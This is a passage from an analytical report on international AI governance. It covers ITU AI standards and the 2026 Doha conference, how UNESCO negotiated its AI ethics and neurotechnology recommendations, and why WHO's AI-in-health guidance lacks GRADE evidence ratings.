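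The ITU Secretary-General's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) counts over 470 AI standards and related publications. The figure includes drafts and documents that are not standards, and the secretariat that produced it was asking for more money for AI in the same report. Most of the items concern AI as a tool in ITU's existing fields, such as managing 5G networks, predicting speech quality, coding images or monitoring the radio spectrum. The multimedia study group accounts for more than 150 Recommendations. Other groups have written a standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems and another on methods for monitoring machine learning. ITU is also working with WHO on medical uses.

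The ITU's security work comes closest to addressing the risks of more capable AI systems. Its security study group has begun developing standards for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. The standards cover the threats agents pose, frameworks for trusting them and ways to manage their identities. If agents from different companies are to deal with one another across networks, they will need an agreed way to prove whom they act for, and the ITU has long experience with digital identity. In a separate project with other standards bodies, the ITU has produced two papers on standards for detecting deepfakes. None of this work limits what AI developers may build or release.

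The ITU also works with ISO and IEC, which write their own AI standards. The three bodies and IEEE, an engineers' association, have built a shared database of over 800 AI standards and technical publications, which should reduce duplication. Because several bodies publish AI standards, a government or company that dislikes an ITU text on AI can usually find another.

### Doha, November 2026

The Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest decision-making body, sets the budget and strategy, elects the leadership and can amend the founding treaties. Xinhua's *Int'l telecom body chief urges cooperation to bridge digital divide* (2026) reported that the conference opened in Doha on 9 November, where Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin asked delegates how to help countries with technologies that advance faster than institutions can adapt.

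Companies and campaign groups have much less standing here than in the study groups. The Internet Society explains that Sector Members attend as observers without a vote, rarely speak in the main meetings and generally do not chair them. They can, however, join smaller ad hoc sessions and lobby delegations. As at the radio conferences, most proposals come from regional groups, so an outsider has to convince a ministry months in advance.

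The Internet Society asked its national chapters to pass its paper to their ministries. The paper opposed a new conference on the 2012 treaty, arguing that it would revive the old split and allow treaty rules on matters that technical bodies handle better. It supported ITU studies on AI that stay within the union's technical remit and do not repeat work done elsewhere.

Other members disagreed about the treaty. Some proposed reopening negotiations, and others proposed ending the review. On 7 November, a group of African countries submitted an amendment to Resolution 146, which governs the review, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. The deadline for proposals had been 19 October, but the conference can accept late ones. Delegations had two days to read the amendment before the conference opened.

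The conference closed on 27 November. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported, based on the ITU's closing announcement, that 179 of the 194 Member States attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the collected texts of the conference. Because a state signs the whole package, its signature is weak evidence that it supported any one decision.

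*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists the agreed priorities. On AI, the ITU is to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support international AI standards and best practices for more efficient and resilient communications technology, and help developing countries build the skills to benefit. This mostly continues the Bucharest mandate. The standards part covers communications technology, roughly where the Internet Society wanted the ITU to stay, and the agreed priority does not mention risks from the most capable models. Governments with opposing views of the ITU's role could all accept it, and study groups can continue nearly all their existing work.

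The public record on the 2012 treaty is thinner. The ITU did not explain in its announcement how the conference had resolved the rival proposals. The published priorities do not include a new treaty conference, which suggests that governments did not agree to call one, though closing announcements tend to omit contentious issues. The provisional Final Acts should contain the answer, but the ITU restricted access to authorized users when it posted them on the last day of the conference, so members of the public have to ask a delegation what the conference decided.

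## UNESCO's recommendations on AI and neurotechnology

UNESCO has gone further on AI than WIPO or the ITU. In November 2021 its General Conference adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, and four years later another on neurotechnology, the devices that record or alter activity in the brain and nerves. Neither is binding on governments. The AI recommendation is much better documented. Its drafts of May and September 2020 and the official account of the negotiations are public, so anyone can compare the wording before the public consultation, after it, and after governments finished negotiating.

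### Six weeks of drafting

On 27 November 2019, governments gave UNESCO the task of drafting a recommendation on the ethics of AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. COMEST, UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science, had already written a preliminary study. In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 experts from all of UNESCO's regions, who served as individuals. The pandemic stopped them from meeting in person, so they worked online and took about six weeks to write the draft.

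UNESCO's staff supplied the drafters with a background paper, *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), dated 10 April. Ten days later, according to UNESCO's web page *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, more than 40 observers from governments, UN bodies and other intergovernmental organizations joined the online discussions and sent in written comments. Governments therefore had a first chance to influence the text a month before the public saw it.

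UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), the experts' draft of 15 May, set out six values, twelve principles and eleven groups of policy actions. It drew mostly on existing principles. The preamble lists human rights treaties, guidelines from the European Union, the AI principles of the OECD (an organization of mostly rich countries), and declarations by engineers, companies and campaigners. The draft has no data on how often AI systems fail or discriminate. That is normal for a text on ethics, but it meant that later disputes over the wording would rarely be about claims that could be tested.

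Sally Radwan, a member of the group who also advised Egypt's government on AI, described the difficulty that November at an Internet Governance Forum session, *Strengthening Implementation Capacities for AI Ethics* (2020). Radwan thought that no text can be both general enough for every country to accept and specific enough to use, so drafters keep diluting the language. Radwan's example was a target of teaching 1% of the population about AI. That means about 50,000 people in Finland, nearly all of whom finished school, and a million in Egypt, where about 30% of people cannot read.

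### Fifty thousand comments

UNESCO consulted the public on its AI ethics recommendation from June to August 2020. The resulting *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reports more than 800 responses to an online form, more than 500 participants in regional online meetings, and about 500 in workshops that partner organizations ran. Together these produced more than 50,000 comments.

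Dafna Feinholz, the UNESCO official who presented the draft at the Internet Governance Forum, attributed all 50,000 comments to the online form, which would mean about 60 per response. UNESCO probably counted every remark on every passage separately. If so, some people went through the draft closely, but the number of people who took part was closer to 1,800.

It is hard to say who they were, because this consultation has no equivalent of WIPO's public database. Neither the September draft nor UNESCO's page on the process breaks down the online responses by country or sector, so they don't show how many companies replied or whether Africa was as thinly represented as it was at WIPO. A few respondents are known because they published their comments. They include Global Partners Digital, a human rights group based in London (GPD, 2020), and Open Net, a South Korean digital rights group that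 sent its *Comments on the first version of a draft text* (2020) to the Asia-Pacific regional meeting. UN bodies responded too. In its *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020), the High-Level Committee on Programmes, speaking for the UN system, called the draft a solid foundation and noted that individual UN bodies had sent detailed comments through the online platform.

The only detailed figures on participants concern the workshops. Algora Lab, a research group in Montreal, organized them, and its members described the results in *Le dialogue inclusif sur l'éthique de l'IA* (Noiseau, Lanteigne et al., 2021). The article gives a total of 611 participants from 54 countries, somewhat more than UNESCO's own figure. Of these, 287 joined groups of eight to ten people, who spent almost three hours on one theme. They worked from an illustrated story about AI in daily life and judged whether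 the draft's proposals were sufficient, relevant and practicable. The other 324 attended shorter, larger sessions, which the organizers concede left little time for argument.

Women made up 49% of participants, but 73% had a university degree, 65% of those who filled in a survey afterwards were between 18 and 34, and people without an internet connection could not take part. The organizers say that the group did not resemble the world's population and was not meant to, because they wanted arguments more than a poll. This is a fair defence of the workshops as a source of ideas, but it does not justify UNESCO calling the result the view of the world's citizens.

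Indigenous participants, who had their own session, were the harshest critics. Some called the process tokenistic and thought the agenda and outcome were settled in advance. They also objected that their session came late in the process. Noiseau and colleagues accepted part of this criticism, since they knew of no earlier UNESCO consultation on AI held specifically with Indigenous Peoples, and the draft was already written when the session took place.

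The experts started reading the feedback in mid-August, met online from 31 August to 4 September, and finished the new draft on 7 September. If they had divided 50,000 comments among 24 people, each would have read about 100 a day for three weeks. They must have relied heavily on summaries, and whoever wrote the summaries probably had more influence than almost any single respondent.

### What the consultation changed

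The September draft is a thorough rewrite. The experts cut the values from six to four and the principles from twelve to ten, and gave gender its own policy area. They also turned several suggestions into instructions. In May they had "encouraged" governments to introduce impact assessments, but in September they wrote that governments "should" do so. Feinholz credited the consultations with the draft's "very strong language". Comparing the two drafts supports this in many places, although the experts could have changed their minds without the consultations.

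The two most important changes concerned transparency. The May draft said that transparency "does not usually include sharing specific code or datasets". The September draft said instead that it might require such sharing where serious harm to human rights is foreseen. It also added a right to know when a decision is based on an algorithm and to ask for an explanation. Companies that regard their code as a trade secret had good reason to prefer the May wording, so they did not control the drafting at this stage.

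Individual requests are harder to trace. Open Net asked for the preamble to cite General Assembly and Human Rights Council resolutions on privacy in the digital age. The May draft already cited a 2019 Council resolution on the subject, and the September draft still cited only that one. The experts did add Indigenous origin to the grounds for non-discrimination, but this did not address the Indigenous participants' complaint about timing.

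One passage became weaker after the consultation. In May the experts had called for continuous research into the risks of "long-term AI", in order "to avoid catastrophic harms". By September both phrases had gone from the paragraph on safety, which now asked for research into the risks of AI technologies in general. The experts also called for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency", where the earlier draft had mentioned only transparency. Someone who worries about the most capable systems would probably have accepted this change if somebody went on to write the standards. Still, the removal of the draft's only reference to catastrophe is striking, and UNESCO published no reason for it.

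Radwan's worry about unequal starting points led UNESCO to commit, in the September draft, to developing a readiness assessment. A country could use it to work out how prepared it is in areas such as law, skills and infrastructure before it tries to apply the rest of the recommendation.

### The chair's filter

Governments took over the text in September 2020. Forty-eight of them, about a quarter of the membership, sent written comments by the end of the year, and UNESCO's staff worked these into the draft in January and February. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), by the Namibian official Immolatrix Linda Geingos, describes the negotiation that followed, which delegates from 102 states attended online. The United States attended only as an observer. It rejoined UNESCO in 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of 2026.

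In the first session, from 26 to 30 April 2021, delegates got through about 25 of the text's more than 130 paragraphs. At that rate, the text would not have been ready for the General Conference in November. The chair, Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, had delegates agree to discuss an amendment only if it met four criteria. It had to be of high importance to the country proposing it, concern the substance of the text, and preserve the effectiveness of the non-binding instrument. It also could not reopen a point already debated, repeat something covered elsewhere or merely adjust the style.

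The first two criteria excluded very little, since any delegation could declare its own amendment important. The criterion on effectiveness excluded more. Supporters of the draft could cite it against amendments they thought too weak, and delegates did reject some proposals on the ground that they had agreed not to weaken the text.

Staff circulated the surviving amendments on 17 May, invited more, and sent out a combined document on 31 May. Delegates then met informally on twelve days in June, for more than 40 hours in all, and worked through over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. Each country could explain its proposals, and many withdrew them when nobody else spoke in support. Delegates could not make decisions at these meetings, but when the formal session resumed on 21 June, they approved most of the paragraphs as they stood.

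The deadline for amendments seems to have mattered as much as the criteria. Iran wanted a reference to a 2005 UN agreement on internet governance, and Russia wanted changes to the passages on impact assessment. Both requests came too late, and the chair would not allow discussion of them. UNESCO's rapporteur recorded the objections instead, which gave the dissatisfied governments something to report at home. The rapporteur does not list any amendments excluded under the four criteria, so the record does not show how strictly the chair applied them.

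The fast pace reduced attendance. Seventy countries took part in the June meetings where delegates did the substantive work, compared with 102 at the formal sessions.

### What governments took out and put in

The table follows some clauses through the three stages.

| Subject | Experts' draft, May 2020 | After the consultation, September 2020 | Governments' text, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing code and data | Not usually part of transparency | May be necessary where serious harm to human rights is foreseeable | Kept |
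| Knowing that an algorithm made a decision | No provision | A right to be aware | People should be informed, but not as a right |
| Impact assessments | Governments "encouraged" to introduce them | Governments "should" introduce them | Governments should introduce frameworks for them |
| Life-and-death decisions | No specific rule | A human makes the final decision | "As a rule", not left to AI |
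| Social scoring and mass surveillance | No ban | No ban in the principle on proportionality | AI should not serve these purposes |
| Sexual orientation as a ground of non-discrimination | Listed | Listed, with gender identity | Neither listed, but "any other grounds" |
| Legal personality for AI systems | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

The loss of the right to be aware is the clearest case of governments undoing something the consultation had produced. Some delegations wanted to use the word "right" only for rights in the UN's 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The other delegations gave way on information about algorithms and on access to information, but privacy stayed a right, though Britain and Singapore would have preferred the Declaration's narrower wording. The objection to creating new rights has some merit, because a committee on AI is an odd place to create a human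 right. The practical loss was small because nobody can enforce the text, but campaigners for national laws can do more with a right than with advice.

Delegates took longer to agree on the list of grounds for non-discrimination. They left it in brackets in April, set up a working group, rejected the group's result and then accepted it in June. Both expert drafts had named sexual orientation. The agreed list, which runs from race and colour to disability, leaves it out, along with gender identity and Indigenous origin. The official record contains no explanation, though many governments have resisted references to sexual orientation and gender identity elsewhere in the UN. The list ends with a reference to any other grounds, so each country can interpret it as it likes.

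Russia proposed inserting the words "on a voluntary basis" in the paragraph asking governments to apply the text. Several delegations rightly thought this was already obvious. But the addition helped those who wanted firm wording on companies. In the last long argument, over how firmly to address companies, delegates agreed not to weaken the wording much because they had just made the text expressly voluntary.

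Governments also made the text harder to check by removing three paragraphs of the preamble that listed earlier reports and declarations, including the principles of the European Union, the OECD and various private bodies. They argued that such lists are always incomplete and soon out of date. The paragraphs are now in an annex to the rapporteur's report, where few readers of the recommendation will look, though Iran wanted them deleted entirely. Delegates only occasionally asked what a passage was based on. When Britain asked about the paragraph on human interconnectedness, the rapporteur supplied references to three writers on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which a person is a person through other people.

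Governments also made the text stronger. The ban on AI for social scoring and mass surveillance was added after September 2020, and there is no dispute over it in the official record. A phrase on protecting whistle-blowers was also added in that period, and delegates kept it although Russia and Iran complained that their laws had no such category. Iran and Russia failed to remove a reference to the precedence of human rights, and Russia failed to replace the term "gender diversity". Singapore warned that a sentence requiring code and data to be shared, without saying with whom, could endanger privacy, trade secrets and security, but delegates kept it.

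The clause against legal personality for AI systems hardly changed at any stage. It is meant to ensure that a person or company is always responsible for what a system does. Only Japan commented on it, saying that there was no international consensus and that the question might matter in future. Nobody offered evidence for either view. The clause had the advantage that it required no change from governments or companies in 2021, when no state was proposing to give an AI system legal personality.

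### How the compromises held

Michal Natorski of Maastricht University had access to governments' written positions and to recordings of the debates on UNESCO's AI recommendation. Natorski (2024), in *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence*, divides governments' preferences into liberal ones, centred on individual rights, and sovereignist ones, centred on states' freedom to run their own affairs. Natorski explains the agreement by two features of the text. It combines norms from both camps without ranking them, and in specific disputes delegates chose ambiguous words that each side could accept. Natorski calls the resulting agreements fragile.

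The AI recommendation's paragraph on human rights and culture asks governments to make AI consistent with human rights and gives those rights precedence. It also calls for respect for local customs and religious traditions. In June 2021, Russia wanted to delete the reference to customs, and both Russia and Iran wanted to delete the precedence given to human rights. The other countries thought the balance was too delicate to change. Iran accepted the phrase "multi-stakeholder approach" on condition that the record showed its own interpretation of the phrase.

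Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for why states agreed to the ban on mass surveillance, which is fairly clear. *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (IPS, 2021) points out that UNESCO's members include countries known to use AI for mass surveillance. These countries probably agreed because states can apply the text voluntarily, according to the first sentence of the news agency's report. A government that does not intend to comply loses little by agreeing.

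GPD, which had commented on the first draft and a later one, assessed the outcome in *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021). It welcomed the ban and thought the final text much better grounded in human rights law than earlier versions, which had suggested that ethics could fill gaps in the human rights framework. GPD and many governments opposed that idea for different reasons. Some delegations feared that ethics would become a way of making new law without their consent, so they insisted that human rights law comes first and that ethical principles only add guidance.

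GPD still thought terms such as "ethical values" and "just" societies were so loose that a government could interpret them in ways that conflict with its legal duties. It also still found the rule on life-and-death decisions too weak, and wanted human oversight of any AI decision with legal effects or serious consequences for human rights.

There is little sign in the record that funders or companies captured the process. Kuwait supplied the chair and helped pay for the first session, but nothing in the rapporteur's account suggests that the text moved towards Kuwaiti preferences. The Netherlands and Japan also contributed money. Companies could join the public consultation but had no vote later, and the clauses they had most reason to dislike mostly survived. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states remain the decisive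 actors in AI diplomacy even when others can take part. UNESCO's case supports this, since more than 1,800 people shaped the September draft but a few dozen delegations then decided which of their contributions to keep.

The secretariat is the only participant that clearly gained. The text recommends readiness assessments and ethical impact assessments, and UNESCO designs and runs both. Russia objected that UNESCO should provide these only on request and that evaluating countries was not its job. Other delegations answered that the text already limited the work to "interested Member States". UNESCO's head of social and human sciences also spoke in defence of the tools as part of its mandate. UNESCO has good reasons to offer practical help with its own recommendation, but it also has an interest in a text that creates demand for its services. The tools first appeared in a draft that its staff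 supported.

### Whether states have acted on it

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), which the General Conference adopted in November, repeats opening words that delegates approved in June in the *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). The whole process took two years, the normal minimum.

There is less evidence about what followed UNESCO's text than about how it was written. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that several developing countries have adopted UNESCO's principles, and that Latin American and Caribbean governments expressly endorsed them in the Santiago Declaration of 2023. However, that declaration is also non-binding, so it does not oblige those governments to apply the principles.

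The readiness assessments, whose method UNESCO published in 2023, come closer to action. National experts, with UNESCO's help, complete a long questionnaire on their country's laws, society, education, economy and infrastructure, which leads to a report with recommendations. Dozens of governments have started or finished one. Chile was among the first, and in 2024 it revised its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to its congress. The assessment plausibly influenced these steps, but the bill sorts AI systems into levels of risk much as the European Union does, so UNESCO can claim only part of the credit. A completed questionnaire is evidence that a ministry was willing to examine itself, but not that anyone has stopped using a harmful system.

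GPD expected the recommendation to feed into the European Union's and the Council of Europe's work on binding rules. The timing suggests this did not happen for social scoring, since the European Commission proposed its own ban in April 2021, days before UNESCO's delegates first met to negotiate. GPD also saw a risk that UNESCO's ethical impact assessment would distract governments from assessments based only on human rights.

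The best test of the recommendation's influence would be to take a specific clause, such as the advice against mass surveillance, and check whether any government has ended a programme and cited the recommendation as a reason. No such case has become well known in the five years since adoption.

### Neurotechnology

UNESCO used almost the same method for its next recommendation. In November 2023 the General Conference asked for a text on neurotechnology. The Director-General again appointed 24 experts, with Hervé Chneiweiss, a French neuroscientist, and Nita Farahany, an American law professor, as co-chairs. They wrote a first version in the spring of 2024 and revised it after a consultation that summer. Government experts negotiated in May 2025, and the General Conference adopted the text in Samarkand that November. The experts could meet in person this time, but the order of the stages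 and the two-year limit were the same, and the experts again drafted a complete text before the public could comment.

The evidence was more varied. Doctors have decades of clinical results on implants that ease the tremors of Parkinson's disease. There is much less evidence that machines will soon read thoughts. In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that volunteers were listening to. Each volunteer had first spent about sixteen hours in the scanner, and the method failed when volunteers deliberately thought of something else. Consumer headsets record far cruder signals. Rules against mind-reading are therefore mostly a precaution, while rules on consent and on the sale of headset data concern products that people can already buy.

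Much of the public argument was about whether people need new rights. Chile changed its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and campaigners wanted other countries to recognize "neurorights". Opponents argued that privacy and freedom of thought already provide enough protection, and that each new right makes the old ones look narrower. UNESCO's text builds mainly on existing rights. In 2021, governments had similarly declined to make awareness of algorithms a right.

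The other hard question was which data to protect. Companies can use eye movements, heart rate and typing speed, as well as brain sensors, to guess that someone is tired or anxious. They could therefore get round a rule that covered only brain signals, but a rule that covered everything hinting at a mental state would apply to ordinary watches and much of online advertising. The experts leaned towards the wider scope because they were more concerned with what a company learns about a person than with the instrument it uses. That scope is harder to turn into law, since a regulator would have to decide when an inference about mood becomes an inference about the mind.

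The recommendation is more definite about particular uses. It advises against giving neurotechnology to children and young people for anything but treatment, because their brains are still developing, and warns employers against using it to monitor productivity. A parliament could copy these warnings fairly easily, but governments have had the text for only a year, so it is too early to tell whether any will.

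UNESCO may yet produce a binding agreement on AI through its 2005 convention on cultural diversity. Szczepanski (2026) reported in February, in *AI*, an article for the French news site Electron Libre, that a large majority of the convention's parties support drafting an additional protocol on the technology because of concerns about cultural diversity and copyright. Governments negotiating a binding protocol could no longer settle disagreements by adding the words "on a voluntary basis".

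## WHO guidance on AI in health

When WHO's staff advise on treatments or health policy, they usually have to follow a formal procedure for finding studies and grading them. In 2019 they applied it to health services that run on mobile phones. A group of invited experts produced WHO's two main documents on AI, from 2021 and 2024. Like UNESCO's ethics text, these documents do not include grades for the evidence behind them.

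### How WHO grades evidence

In 2007 Andrew Oxman and two colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that WHO's recommendations relied mainly on expert opinion and seldom on systematic reviews. That year the Director-General set up a Guidelines Review Committee, with about 30 members from WHO's regions and from outside. According to WHO's handbook for guideline writers (2014), the committee reviews each guideline twice, first as a plan and then as a finished text. It judges the method and gives no advice on the technical content.

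WHO staff first break the problem into questions with four parts: the people affected, the measure under consideration, the alternative, and the outcomes that matter. A specialist team does a systematic review for each question. Outside experts who have declared their interests then use the results to write the recommendations. Companies do not fund this work, and their staff mostly take no part in it. A standard guideline takes 9 to 24 months.

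The review team grades the evidence with a method called GRADE, which has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. The level is how confident the team is that the true effect is close to the estimated one. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from other studies at low. The team lowers the grade if the studies were badly run, had conflicting results, looked at the wrong kind of patient or had too few patients, or if researchers seem to have left unwelcome results unpublished. It can raise the grade of evidence from non-randomized studies, for example when the effect is very large.

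The handbook gives the example of freezing abnormal cells in the cervix. In the only randomized trial, the more serious abnormalities came back in 1 of 29 treated women and 2 of 31 untreated women. That is about 30 fewer cases per 1,000 women, but with so few cases the true figure could be anywhere from 62 fewer to 230 more. The rating of the evidence started at high, then dropped one level because all the women had the mildest kind of abnormality and two more because the numbers were so small, which left it at very low.

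The panel then decides how strongly to recommend the treatment, based on the certainty of the evidence, the balance of benefits and harms, the cost, and how much patients care about each outcome. The panel can still recommend a treatment when the evidence is weak, but the recommendation is usually conditional instead of strong.

### A worked example from 2019

The 2019 guideline on digital health followed this procedure. According to WHO (2019), advisers first met in February 2016, chose the questions that September with the help of online surveys, and wrote the recommendations in June 2018. WHO released the guideline in April 2019 (Mulero, 2019, *WHO Releases First Guideline on Digital Health Interventions*), more than three years after the first meeting.

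The first recommendation concerns birth notification, in which a health worker or someone else in the community reports a birth by mobile phone so that the authorities can register the child and offer care. WHO (2019) rated the evidence that this works as very low certainty and found no evidence on what it costs. Interviews and similar studies suggested that health workers would probably accept it, though some communities might be reluctant to report stillbirths or births to unmarried mothers.

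The panel recommended birth notification anyway, but "only in specific contexts or conditions", the middle of the guideline's three grades of recommendation. The condition is that the health system or the civil registry can respond to the messages. The panel reasoned that reporting a birth is the first step towards other services and that a phone is probably the quickest way to do it. The review found no evidence of effectiveness for reporting deaths by phone, and the panel recommended it only as part of rigorous research. Of the ten recommendations, only the one on training health workers by phone had no such restriction.

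The recommendation closest to AI covers decision support, software that combines a patient's details with treatment rules to help a health worker choose what to do. The review suggested that it may help community health workers' patients take their medicines but may make little or no difference to their health. The panel recommended it only for tasks the worker is already trained to do. The panel was also encouraged by studies of desktop systems, which the guideline had not reviewed. This step in its reasoning is weak, but the panel disclosed it, so readers can discount it.

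### The AI guidance of 2021 and 2024

WHO began work on AI ethics in 2017 with a consultation it organized with a University of Miami centre led by Ken Goodman, according to WHO's *Health Ethics & Governance*. The Director-General appointed an expert group in September 2019. WHO describes the group's members as experts in ethics, digital technology, law and human rights, and health ministry officials.

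ITU (2022), which republished the resulting guidance, credits Rohit Malpani, a consultant, as lead writer. WHO officials Andreas Reis and Sameer Pujari led the work. Effy Vayena of ETH Zurich and Partha Majumder of India's National Institute of Biomedical Genomics co-chaired the group.

Unlike WIPO and UNESCO, which invited public comments in 2020, WHO chose its reviewers. One was a critic, the campaign group Privacy International. In *Our analysis of the WHO report on Ethics and Governance*, the group called the report thorough but thought WHO should have done more to challenge the assumption that AI is bound to bring benefits. WHO also submitted a draft to its joint focus group with the ITU in January 2021 (WHO, *Draft Guidance document*, 2021). Focus groups admit people from outside the ITU's membership, so this was the closest WHO came to an open consultation. A researcher could compare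 the draft with the final text of June 2021 to see what the reviewers changed.

The guidance sets out six principles, including protecting patients' autonomy, explaining how systems work and making sure somebody is accountable for them. It also makes recommendations to governments, developers and health services. It draws on published studies, laws, earlier declarations of principles and examples of systems in use. It is not based on a systematic review for each recommendation, and it does not state how certain the evidence is.

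The second document, WHO's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (Malpani, Reis and colleagues, 2024), covers large multimodal models, which can take in and produce several kinds of material, such as text and images. It appeared in January, fourteen months after the release of ChatGPT. Malpani was again the lead author. The University of Copenhagen's research listing names 27 authors, who are Malpani, five WHO officials and 21 outside experts, including both co-chairs and Goodman. The document has more than 40 recommendations, including that governments should make a regulator responsible for approving such models for medical use and should require independent audits after release.

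| | Digital health guideline, 2019 | AI ethics guidance, 2021 | Guidance on multimodal models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 38 months from the first meeting | 21 months from the experts' appointment | 14 months from ChatGPT's release |
| Basis of the recommendations | Systematic reviews and a panel's judgement | Published sources and an expert group's judgement | Published sources and the same group's judgement |
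| Certainty of the evidence | Stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Strength of each recommendation | Stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Why the AI guidance has no grades

Under WHO's internal manual, any publication that contains recommendations counts as a guideline, whatever its title, and both AI documents contain them. The 2014 handbook exempts texts that state established principles, such as human rights. This exemption fits the six principles well but is hard to justify for advice on audits and regulators. Writers may also depart from GRADE if the review committee approves the reason, though the handbook calls such cases rare. WHO keeps much of the committee's material on its intranet, so outsiders cannot easily check which route the AI documents took.

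Unfamiliarity with the method was not the reason, because one of the 21 outside experts, Najeeb Al-Shorbaji, had been among the WHO directors who oversaw the handbook.

The practical reason is a lack of evidence. A GRADE review compares a measure with an alternative on a given outcome. A reviewer could ask whether patients come to less harm in countries that audit medical chatbots than in countries that do not, but in 2023 hardly any country had audited one, so a search would have found nothing.

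WHO has used GRADE to assess at least one use of AI. In March 2021, three months before the ethics guidance, its tuberculosis programme recommended that software may replace human readers in checking chest X-rays for signs of the disease in people aged 15 and over. It rated the evidence as low certainty and made the recommendation conditional. The question suited GRADE because reviewers could compare the software with radiologists on the same X-rays. WHO's handbook also has a separate chapter on tests and diagnostic tools, which include many medical AI products.

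WHO could therefore have handled the testable claims in its AI guidance separately from the rest. One such claim was the warning that doctors may trust a model's suggestion too readily. A review could have compared how often doctors miss an error with and without the suggestion in front of them. Other advice, such as telling patients when a machine is involved, hardly needs a trial. GRADE already has an ungraded category for this kind of advice, the good practice statement.

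### An attempt to test medical AI

In July 2018 the ITU and WHO set up the Focus Group on Artificial Intelligence for Health, which could have supplied some of the missing measurements. Thomas Wiegand, an executive director of the Fraunhofer HHI research institute in Berlin, chaired it. It reported to the ITU's multimedia study group, which also worked on camera systems. ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health* describes the focus group's aim as "a standardized assessment framework" for AI in health.

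The organizers planned to benchmark medical AI by running competing programs on the same cases and scoring the answers. Volunteers formed a topic group for each medical problem, such as skin disease, dental care or falls among elderly people. Each group was to define the task and collect cases for which doctors had established the right answer. It would keep some of these cases secret, because a developer who has seen the test cases can train a program on them and get a high score that means little. The organizers would then run the programs on the secret cases.

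Hospitals, universities and companies offered cases and expertise. The makers of symptom checkers, programs that suggest what might be wrong with a patient, joined a topic group led by one of them, the German company Ada Health. The companies were useful members because they knew how such programs fail, but they also had an interest in a test that their own products would pass. The group built a small prototype that scored simple programs on invented patients. To go further, it needed a shared vocabulary, because each company had its own list of symptoms and diseases.

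Data remained scarce, and the papers of the eighteenth meeting, in March 2023, included an updated call for "use cases, benchmarking, and data" (ITU, 2023). The focus group closed that summer with 36 deliverables on ethics, regulation, technology and clinical evaluation, according to ITU. ITU (2023) reports that 179 people attended the closing meeting, and that organizers would archive any document that was not mature enough and give the others a final edit and a two-week consultation.

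These documents include benchmarking procedures for particular uses, but the focus group did not leave a working service where a hospital could look up a product's score. This is probably because hospitals find it hard to share patient records, and doctors have to be paid or persuaded to label them. Developers also had little reason to submit a product, since no regulator required a score and a bad one would hurt sales.

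Even a complete benchmark would have provided only part of the evidence needed, because a program can do well on stored images without making any patient healthier. GRADE rates evidence lower when it measures a proxy for health. The focus group recognized this gap, and its *Clinical evaluation of AI for health* (ITU, 2023) separately covers how to evaluate such systems in medical practice.

### What expert guidance gains and loses

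The 2021 document took 21 months, which is near the top of the range for an ordinary graded guideline, and in emergencies WHO can produce graded advice in one to three months. The 2021 document is therefore weak evidence for the usual defence of expert guidance, that it is fast. The 2024 document is better evidence, because WHO already had an expert group in place when the new models appeared.

The better defence is that experts can warn about harms before anyone has measured them. By 2023 people were already asking chatbots for medical advice, and waiting for trials would have left ministries without WHO guidance. GRADE would also be a poor fit for this technology for a long time. A trial of one model is indirect evidence about its successor, so the grade would fall each time developers released a new version. A company could then quote "very low certainty" as though it meant that a warning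 was false, when it means only that the evidence is too weak to tell whether the warning is true.

Readers of the guidance cannot tell strong claims from weak ones, because it has no labels to separate findings from forecasts. Some harms had good evidence by 2021. For example, in 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in *Science* that a program American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care underrated the needs of Black patients, because it predicted spending rather than illness. The panel that recommended birth notification in 2019 also relied on judgement, but it told readers so.

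Without grades, more depends on who the experts are, and WHO's choices overlap a good deal with the focus group's. Reis led the ethics guidance for WHO and also chaired the focus group's ethics working group, and Pujari was the focus group's vice-chair. Fraunhofer HHI's *Ethics and governance of AI for health* (2021) reports that this working group presented the WHO guidance to the focus group in September 2021. The focus group then issued the guidance as its first deliverable. Readers who find the same advice in WHO and ITU publications may therefore mistake it for two separate opinions.

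This matches one sign of capture by a circle of experts, but the other signs are weaker. The 21 outside experts come from many countries, including China, India, Japan, South Africa and Uganda, and some are campaigners. WHO also sought a review from a group suspicious of the technology. UNESCO's panel reached similar principles on transparency, human oversight and responsibility, which gives a rough check on WHO's conclusions. The check was not fully independent, because Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher, sat on both panels and both drew on the same earlier declarations.

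### Use by governments, and work since 2025

There is little evidence that regulators have based decisions on WHO's AI documents. The closest link is a WHO publication from October 2023 on regulating AI for health, which grew out of the focus group's working group on regulation. Officials from national regulators, including the US Food and Drug Administration, helped write it, which shows that they were interested but not that they changed any rules afterwards. Personal links may matter more than the texts. For example, Roli Mathur, one of the outside experts, worked for India's medical research council, which issued its own ethical guidelines on AI in 2023.

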